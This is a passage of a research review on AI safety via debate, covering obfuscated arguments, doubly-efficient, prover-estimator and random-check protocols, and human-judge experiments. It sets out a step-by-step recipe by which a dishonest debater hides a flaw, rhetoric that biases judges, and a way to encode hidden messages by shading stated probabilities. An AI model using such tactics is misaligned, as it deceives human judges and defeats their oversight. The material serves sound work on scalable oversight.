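People who act only on explained, proved or tested answers cannot act on any truth whose full justification is too long for them to read. Supporters of debate hope to make many of these truths usable, because a judge has to follow only one path through the justification. But the proofs that support this hope assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater with limited computing power might know that an opponent's argument is false and still be unable to find the mistake. A judge would then have little reason to trust a long argument just because nobody had found a mistake in it, even when the argument was honest and its conclusion true.

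### Debates about physics problems

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this problem arose when people debated physics questions, about such things as an iceberg, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track, in front of judges who knew less physics. Many of the first judges, recruited online, were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still find the debates hard.

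In each round, the debaters stated claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The team changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new trick. One trick was to exaggerate certainty. If a claim is 98 percent likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99 percent will look more accurate 98 times out of 100 than one who says 98 percent. The team therefore stopped counting wins and used a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, which favours the honest debater on average.

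Another trick survived all the changes. To defend a wrong answer, a debater can follow this recipe:

1. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim would support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
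4. Defend these new statements in the same way, and keep going.

The result is an obfuscated argument. The debater who builds it does not know where the mistake is either.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic, where "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose both debaters know that a statement F is false. The dishonest one picks a statement A that neither of them can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but which one depends on whether A is true. The dishonest debater then supports each claim with two more, using two further statements that nobody can settle, B and C.

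| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Each of the four claims is 75 percent likely to be true, although they cannot all be true. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each is 99.9 percent likely to be true.

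### Why the judge cannot tell the arguments apart

The honest debater's best reply to such an argument is that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and that at least one of them must be. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument for a true answer. In both debates, one side says the argument is very likely sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

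Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a single mistake would ruin it. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding that mistake. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawless or to contain one mistake, finding no mistake in those 100 steps would lower the chance of a mistake only from 50 to 49.7 percent. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 100 steps were wrong, the same 100 checks would expose a false argument about 64 percent of the time.

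Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. Two of them already had around 30 steps when the debaters had worked out less than half of each. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps all being true, a judge has to be more than 99.6 percent certain of each step to be 90 percent certain of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single small claim to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably too much to ask.

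The honest debater could try to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. One reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. A team member agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried about how the honest debater would argue the point. The debater's only reason might be a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that a certain approach makes things messy.

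### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Suppose two debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can show that it does without finding them, because some tests show that a number is not prime without identifying its factors. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13.

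The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Anyone who could reliably answer such questions could find the smaller prime with about 1,000 of them, halving the range each time. The dishonest debater can also accept the result of the honest debater's test but claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works.

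Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could point out that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference between the honest and the obfuscated arguments, and they believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, and one reader wondered whether the problem was peculiar to physics.

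### From NEXP to MA

The earlier theory suggested that debate with cross-examination could settle any problem in NEXP, where the full argument may be far too long to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are themselves fast programs, a judge can trust the outcome only for problems in a much smaller class, MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a complete written proof, and Arthur, a fast program that may toss coins, checks it, with the same limits on errors as in other interactive proofs.

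This removes much of the point of having a debate, because developers who can check every step can instead ask each side for its whole argument and check it with a model trained to imitate a human checker. They could still check far longer arguments than a person could read, but only arguments that are small compared with the computing power available for training.

Barnes and Christiano also argued that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident of many more answers than they can defend to a layperson. An expert's concepts keep the reasoning short, and without them it can become enormous. The expert may also trust those concepts because they have worked before, not because of any argument from simpler principles. A model that had learned its own concepts from data would be in the same position. It could have good reason to be confident in a correct answer but only a long and fragile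 argument to offer the judge.

### Writing everything down

Theorists have since looked for rules that protect an honest debater with limited computing power. In the simplest version, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning. The other, Bob, names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debate is doubly efficient because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do much work.

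The method assumes that Alice can write an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step. Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, so a judge could settle a dispute about a thousand-page contract by reading a few sentences.

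Obfuscation fails here because the dishonest debater cannot hide the mistake. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, a debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor up to its square root, which is about 10^308 numbers.

People may disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice state probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study, predicting that 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

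This version needs a limit, K, on how much the result depends on individual judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final result may shift by at most K points. The number of judgements the debate needs grows with K². In a fragile argument, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method then saves nothing. The published protocol also needs far too many judgements to use as written, because even when K is 1, its constants require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

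Doubly-efficient debate lets a judge check arguments that fit in MA with little work, but it does not extend debate to arguments beyond MA. The original debate proposal let debaters explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write out. In doubly-efficient debate, the whole argument must be written out, so a programmer defending a large change to some software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

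### Doubting an argument without finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of them is to be true, but does not have to say which of them is false. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks he got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. A person judges the last claim.

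Suppose Alice defends the false statement F with the four logical claims above. Bob can give each claim a 75 percent chance of being true and a zero percent chance that all four are true. This lets him reject F without knowing where the mistake is. Alice has to bet against one of his numbers. If she bets that 75 percent is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0).

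But a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against the truth. Suppose a true conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and all of them are. Bob can pretend that exactly one is false and that he does not know which. He gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion a zero percent chance. He is off by only ten points on each claim, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

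The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. An argument is stable to degree ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The ten-claim argument has a ρ of 10. If an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4. To deny that conclusion completely, Bob would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some of the studies, which gives Alice a much larger error to expose.

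Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in this game if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to each claim in it. Here d is the number of times she splits a claim. If Bob denies a true claim, he must either keep lying until a person judges the last claim or switch to honest numbers that contradict his earlier ones. Either way, Alice collects a reward, and the rewards rise each round so that this one outweighs her earlier losses.

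They also proved that for any dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward from false answers close to zero. Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice if each split produces few claims, but going from two claims per split to ten multiplies the computing power he needs by at least 17 million.

When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, because it cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. It then returns no usable answer, which developers can detect because her average reward stays below a known threshold. They can therefore use the protocol safely without knowing whether an argument is stable, but they lose some truths. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

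### How often stable arguments exist

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that, for the original definition, a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge at the end. The proof combines the evidence by majority vote. The paper leaves open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence were independent. Bowkis and colleagues raised the same difficulty about research papers that share a mistaken assumption.

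Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that it should not change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the new protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. She argued that one could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that the difficulty was doing so without also ignoring honest arguments that looked the same. The protocol restores soundness for debaters with limited computing power, but it restores completeness only for stable arguments.

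Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. She thought it plausible that the 2020 recipe would not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have won more often by using several independent lines of evidence. Second, a better protocol might identify when the debaters would know where to look for a mistake. For example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a lemma in the long proof about the primality test is right, but there is no such shortcut for the search for factors.

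Jacob Pfau, another researcher on debate, proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Debaters who can see a textbook's proof would try to convince a judge who cannot see it that the proof does or does not use a particular theorem. There may be several correct proofs, so the debaters would have to argue about which one a textbook author would find natural. That judgment resembles the research taste that experts find hard to defend, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for it would look like.

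The theorem also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the mistake is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob could also see Alice's reasoning. The guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger than Bob.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, is about the judge's effort rather than the debaters'. Its protocol lets a judge settle a long debate by reading only a few bits, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better. If a judge reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, there are only about a million positions the judge could read across all possible debates. The judge therefore needs to read more than 20 bits when the answer depends on every bit of a question longer than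 that. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most a few bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not solve the problem of obfuscation, but they show that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle. If Bob knows where a mistake is, he can point to it in 20 bits, but the protocol does not help him find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

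### Checking at random, and the best that any rules can do

In October 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for arguments that are stable in the corrected sense. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues about that one. He uses the structure of the argument to work out the probability of picking each claim, so he doesn't need to know which of them are false.

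Li and colleagues use the example of a research paper whose claim holds if most published papers on a question support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers on the question. The table gives the chance that a single random check exposes Alice if her conclusion is wrong.

| What Alice says | Fewest papers she must have misreported | Chance that one check exposes her |
|---|---|---|
| 90 papers support it, and 50 are enough | 41 | 46% |
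| 66 papers support it, and 50 are enough | 17 | 26% |
| 50 papers support it, and 50 are enough | 1 | 2% |
| All 99 papers support it, and all 99 are needed | 1 | 1% |

This chance is 1/ρ, which links stability directly to the number of checks. Suppose Alice splits each claim into 99 others, over three levels, and Bob has at least a 25 percent chance of following the lie at each level. One debate then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and 191 debates have at least a 95 percent chance. Checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

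The new guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. The new guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But Alice must still be able to find a stable argument and answer every claim in it.

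They also proved that no other rules could do substantially better if the judge's side can learn whether the final claims are true only by asking people. To be right 95 percent of the time about the argument with 10,000 necessary steps, whether or not it contains a mistake, the judge would need at least 9,000 human judgements. The problem that Barnes and Christiano found is therefore not just a weakness of their particular rules.

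The proof leaves two possibilities open. Bob may be able to answer many of the same questions as Alice, and a protocol might use his knowledge to find mistakes faster than random checks can. Debaters might also exploit the inner workings of human judgement instead of treating it as a black box, but Li and colleagues think this implausible.

### Whether training would find the winning arguments

A winning strategy is useful only if training can find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues criticize earlier theory for assuming that it can. They also think an AI's advantage over people will probably come less from raw computation than from having learned things about the world that people have not.

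In Lechner and colleagues' model, two debaters face a series of questions. For each question, the Proposer gives an answer and argues for it, the Responder argues against it, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters do not know in advance what convinces this judge, and they see the verdicts but never the correct answers. The researchers count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

They first show that it matters how developers measure a debater's success. Suppose a question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth. With the other, the verdict depends on the Responder's reply. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, and the Responder replies weakly, the wrong answer wins. The Proposer then has no reason to change its answer. Over 1,000 rounds, this pair would be wrong at least 250 times on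 average.

If the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, the Responder can play this badly and still count as optimal, because every reply loses against a perfect Proposer. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a better reply could have avoided. The Responder then always attacks, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

Even this measure can fail, as another example shows. The debaters know in advance the answer to every question except one, but for each new question they have to guess which argument the judge will find conclusive. They can be wrong on half of the questions if they compete for verdicts, but make at most one mistake if they cooperate to find the right answer. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate deserves more attention, and add that a few wrong verdicts from the judge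 can cause disproportionately many wrong answers.

These examples are deliberately artificial, and they do not show that language models would fail in the same way, since a model that already knows a great deal about people can often predict what will convince them. But the examples do show that training may not produce an honest debater even when the honest debater has a winning strategy.

### Which truths an honest debater could defend

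The new protocols help most with truths that humans aren't convinced of because the justification is too long. Whether they help depends on how that justification is structured.

| Truth | What an honest debater could do |
|---|---|
| The result of a million-step calculation | Write out every step and let the opponent name a mistake |
| A conclusion that two-thirds of the studies in a field support | Let the opponent choose studies at random for people to check |
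| A theorem whose only known proof is too long to write out and needs every step | Nothing, unless the debater finds a shorter or more stable proof |
| The fact that no better transit plan exists | Show that the opponent cannot find a better plan |
| An expert's sense that a project will fail | Offer independent evidence, if there is any that people can judge |

The transit plan shows how limited computing power weakens debate. A perfect opponent would name a better plan if there were one, but real debaters may both fail to find it, and even one such plan would make the claim "no other plan is better" false. For most purposes, a plan that beats every alternative anyone can find is good enough. But some safety claims have the same form, such as a developer's claim that no input will make a system behave dangerously.

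Alice may still be able to defend a truth when one argument for it is unstable, because she needs only one stable argument and training rewards her for finding it. A programmer whose code is correct for delicate reasons can add many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. This is possible less often in mathematics, where most proofs fail if one step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of their mathematical claims and debate only the rest.

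Knowledge from patterns in data remains the hardest case. Barnes and Christiano thought debate was poorly suited to it, and none of the later theorems shows how to turn an intuition into claims that a layperson can check. They all assume that the argument can be split into pieces people could follow, and that people will judge the last piece correctly, or at least be right on average. If people reject that piece as firmly as vos Savant's readers rejected her answer, an honest debater can lose even with a stable argument.

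## Whether people change their minds when the truth is argued well

Researchers have tested whether people accept a well-argued truth by having them judge questions with known answers after hearing a case for each side. In the early experiments, the judges could not see a text that the debaters had read. Later experiments also recorded what the judges believed beforehand, which makes them more useful for studying truths that people tend to reject.

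### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Judges who had not read the text chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote a convincing case for each answer, but reading both cases did not make the judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well as people who saw no arguments.

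Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with skilled debaters and longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. Each could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The comparison condition, called consultancy, used a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

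Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. They were right in 74 percent of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued without an opponent. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, as judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers, so it did little harm as a consultant.

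In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. If judges had got all of these right, accuracy would have been about 91 percent, close to the 92.5 percent that Michael and colleagues took as the ceiling because some questions had faulty or arguable answers. Better debaters would not have prevented every error, since judges also missed clear arguments or stopped too early. But when the truth lost because its debater overlooked the best evidence, the loss doesn't show that judges could not have been convinced.

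*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger language models as debaters. Each model wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. After three rounds, human judges who could not read the story they were asked about were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent with a single adviser and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could read the story would probably have scored 89 percent or more, so debate made up for nearly all of the accuracy lost by not reading it.

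### Missing information and missing understanding

The judges in these experiments lacked information that they could easily have understood. The stories were in plain English, and a judge could have learned what the debaters knew by reading for an hour or less. Once the honest debater quoted the decisive sentence, the judge could understand it. The software also verified the quotations, so neither side could invent them. In the coin-toss example, this would be like letting the truthful adviser show a photograph of the coin.

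The results therefore show that debate can bring out a fact that one side would prefer to hide. They provide little evidence about truths that are unconvincing because the justification is too long or needs concepts that the judge lacks. A judge who knows no physics could read a whole physics paper and still not know whether its conclusion follows. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may outdo their supervisors in ways other than having read more.

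The judges also had no reason to resist the truth, because they had no prior opinions about the plots of obscure stories. In 91 percent of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent. Recchia and colleagues point out that neutral judges are ideal for debate because they have no existing belief to confirm.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

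In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

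Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false. Both could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could question the debaters but not open the sources. They gave an answer and their confidence in it before and after the discussion. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser that was right half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

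The comparison somewhat favours debate because Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two conditions at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The experimenters then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had practice by then. The two groups started with similar accuracy, but thoughtful people may gain more from any kind of argument.

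Dividing the judges into mainstream and sceptical also says less about resistance to the truth than one might expect. Before the debates, the mainstream judges were right 64 percent of the time and the sceptics 62 percent, so a person's general outlook hardly predicted whether they were wrong about a particular claim. Both groups then gained seven points. How sure people were of a wrong answer mattered more:

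| Confidence in the first answer | Wrong answers corrected by debate | Wrong answers corrected by a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 62% | 54% |
| 40–70% | 50% | 47% |
| Above 70% | 33% | 42% |

None of the differences between debate and the single adviser in this table is statistically significant. But two-thirds of the confident judges who started out wrong were still wrong after hearing the truth defended for three rounds.

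### Wrong judges corrected and right judges misled

Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and pictures of black holes, so that roughly half of their judges would start with a false belief. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that working quantum computers exist or that nobody has built one. The judge then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones, in this case that a consulting firm expects thousands of quantum computers by 2030 or that it expects only the first by then. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again. The experimenters showed the judges all the text but asked them not to look anything up.

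Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who heard a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 percent, while their accuracy fell slightly.

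These counts separate the two errors. The table shows how many wrong answers the judges corrected and how many right ones they gave up, with the same figures for the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

| Study and condition | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
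| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |

In both studies, debate helped almost entirely by protecting people who were already right. It corrected about as many wrong answers as a single adviser who argued for the truth only half the time. When that adviser did argue for the truth, it corrected a much larger share of wrong answers than debate did. In the COVID-19 experiment, it corrected 31 of 40 wrong answers from mainstream judges, or 78 percent, which fits the high rates in other experiments on single advisers. Hearing the other side gives people reasons to keep what they already believe, whether it is right or wrong. But a developer can't just drop the opponent, because nobody knows in advance which adviser is telling the truth.

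The rates also allow a rough estimate of how unpopular a truth can be and still win most debates. Let f be the share of judges who believe it beforehand. At the rates that Carro and colleagues found, the share who believe it afterwards is

0.89f + 0.35(1 − f),

which is more than half if f is above about 28 percent. At the rates for the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment, the threshold is about 16 percent. Debate could thus reward many truths that most people at first reject, but not those that hardly anyone accepts. The true thresholds are probably higher, because people may hold a nearly universal misconception more firmly than the beliefs in these experiments.

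The limit is clearest among people who began with a false general belief. Debate raised their accuracy on the specific question from 20 to 44 percent, but most still chose the falsehood. The group had only 45 people, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent. If it is below 50 percent, a system trained to win debates in front of such judges would learn to defend the falsehood.

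### More judges, and models in place of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted people who had seen the same debate into threes and took the majority vote, which was right 63 percent of the time after the debate, up from 43 percent before it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65 percent. But prior belief still affected accuracy. The vote was right 83 percent of the time when most of the three held the true general belief, compared with 42 percent when most held the false one. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes made no difference (63 percent before, 62 percent after).

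A developer could instead discard uncertain verdicts. In the debates that people judged alone or before a discussion, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those where the judge reported confidence of at least 75. Discarding uncertain verdicts avoids some bad rewards but leaves many questions without a reward.

It is less clear whether a corrected belief spreads to related questions. Another 89 people judged a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

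Models would judge most training debates in place of people, and debate may not change their verdicts as it changes people's. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to judge as someone with a false general belief would. Its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after debates, while the accuracy of people with false beliefs rose. In the COVID-19 experiment, models given a real judge's background and beliefs matched that judge's verdicts on debates only 66 percent of the time. These models only followed a description of a person, and a model trained on many human verdicts might do better.

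All of these judgements, such as whether quantum computers exist, were fairly easy to understand, and Carro and colleagues note that their questions did not need long reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether debate can overcome weak false beliefs about simple facts, not firm ones about difficult facts. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and had no outside experts check them.

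### Rhetoric that helps either side

A true answer can also lose to a false one that is presented more impressively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Language models wrote and screened the debates, but only people gave the verdicts in the results. Each person judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and a correct verdict earned a 50-cent bonus.

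In most debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a common bias. That side stressed a favourable point early to influence how the rest was judged, made its speeches longer, used technical jargon, or relied on a fallacy such as a false choice between two options. The other side's speeches stayed the same. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ran from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

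Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so the average measures the effect of rhetoric already selected to work. Training would also select for such rhetoric, since it rewards whatever wins. The effect might cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks, but the study manipulated only one side at a time. The tricks would favour falsehood if they helped weak cases more than strong ones, but the average combines the two.

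Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. Overall, judges apparently did little better than guessing. This does not show that debate failed, because the experiment had no condition without debate, and the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers of the story had been most inclined to blame.

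Eighty-eight judges noticed the rhetoric and correctly named the manipulated side. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the others 46 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence. That might help, but people who look for physical evidence may be better judges anyway.

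### A correct verdict and a chosen impression

Suppose debate overcomes all of this and the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that the winning debater may still have influenced the judge's other beliefs. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. Many different pieces of true evidence would show this, but the debater chooses those that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also blames the maintenance crew. The opponent gains nothing by objecting, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

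Their paper is theoretical and involved no human judges. It analyses the form of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob may challenge it. Bob can prove an error only if it is large enough to show up in a sample of human judgements. Alice can therefore adjust every number slightly up or down to encode a message and still win about as often as before. The amount of information in her numbers grows with the number of steps and with the square of the size of the adjustment.

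In this protocol, even in the least demanding case, Alice can safely shade each probability by only about 0.04 percentage points, so she would need on the order of six million steps to convey the answer to one yes-or-no question. An ordinary debate has no such limit on which true facts a debater mentions or in what order. But Holland and colleagues measure only how much information the debate carries, so experiments would be needed to find out whether people pick up the intended impression.

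As a partial remedy, they also let Bob challenge a steady drift in Alice's numbers over many steps. Checking 100 steps together exposes shading about ten times smaller than checking one step does, but it takes the verifier more work. This works where Alice's statements are numbers that someone can compare with human judgements. It would not catch a debater who said only true things about the bridge and left out the earthquake.

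### Letting the opponent overrule people

If judges make predictable mistakes, the rules of debate could account for them. Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to do this in a 2025 post for UK AISI. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions with answers of his choice, as long as the set makes up no more than ε of all questions.

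Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob may overrule people on 100 of them. If Alice defends a falsehood, her argument must rely on a question that people get wrong. There are at most 100 of those, so Bob can correct them all and she loses. For example, if she argues that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem, Bob can overrule the popular answer that two closed doors must be equally likely to hide the prize.

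Bob can also replace people's correct judgements with wrong ones, so Alice can't defend some truths. If her honest argument needs all 30 of its human judgements to be right, Bob wins by reversing one. If it needs only a majority of 201 judgements, and people get all of them right, she still has 101 after he reverses 100. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. This resembles the stability conditions in other protocols, except that the errors are in human judgement.

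The rule makes debate sounder, but also less complete, because it doesn't help with a truth that people reject at the final step. If Alice honestly argues for switching doors and people deny that the host's choice matters, only Bob may change their answer, and he has no reason to. Alice needs another argument, such as the results of playing the game many times.

Whether it helps also depends on which questions the fraction is taken from. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters would put to them. If ε is 1 percent of the questions people normally face, and half a percent of those questions are about AI safety, Bob can overrule every human judgement about AI safety, and Alice cannot defend any truth that depends on one. One commenter made a similar point about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The programs relevant to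 that question are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob could overrule every answer about them.

If the fraction instead refers to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overrule only one in a hundred of them, and many more truths survive. But the developer then has to assume that people are right about 99 percent of those questions, which is much harder to believe because dishonest debaters would steer toward the questions that people get wrong. People might be right about nearly all everyday questions and still be wrong about most of the strange ones that debaters find.

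The developer must also stop Bob from deciding what to overrule as he goes along. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it afresh, for each question, whether it would overrule the human answer. The developer can test the copy on random questions to check that it does not overrule too many. The copy would have to know in advance which human answers to distrust, which may be very hard.

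Nobody knows what ε should be. In the experiments above, judges got between 12 percent and nearly half of the debates wrong, and an ε that large would leave Alice few arguments. But those were verdicts on whole debates, and people may make fewer mistakes on the small questions at the end of a well-designed one. A reply in the post's discussion suggested having teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, to see how often ordinary judges were wrong. Where that is impossible, the developer could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little. That would base ε on how many truths could be lost with debate still useful, but it wouldn't show that human errors were rare enough for the protocol to be safe.

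## Whether truth wins when models are trained to debate before weaker judges

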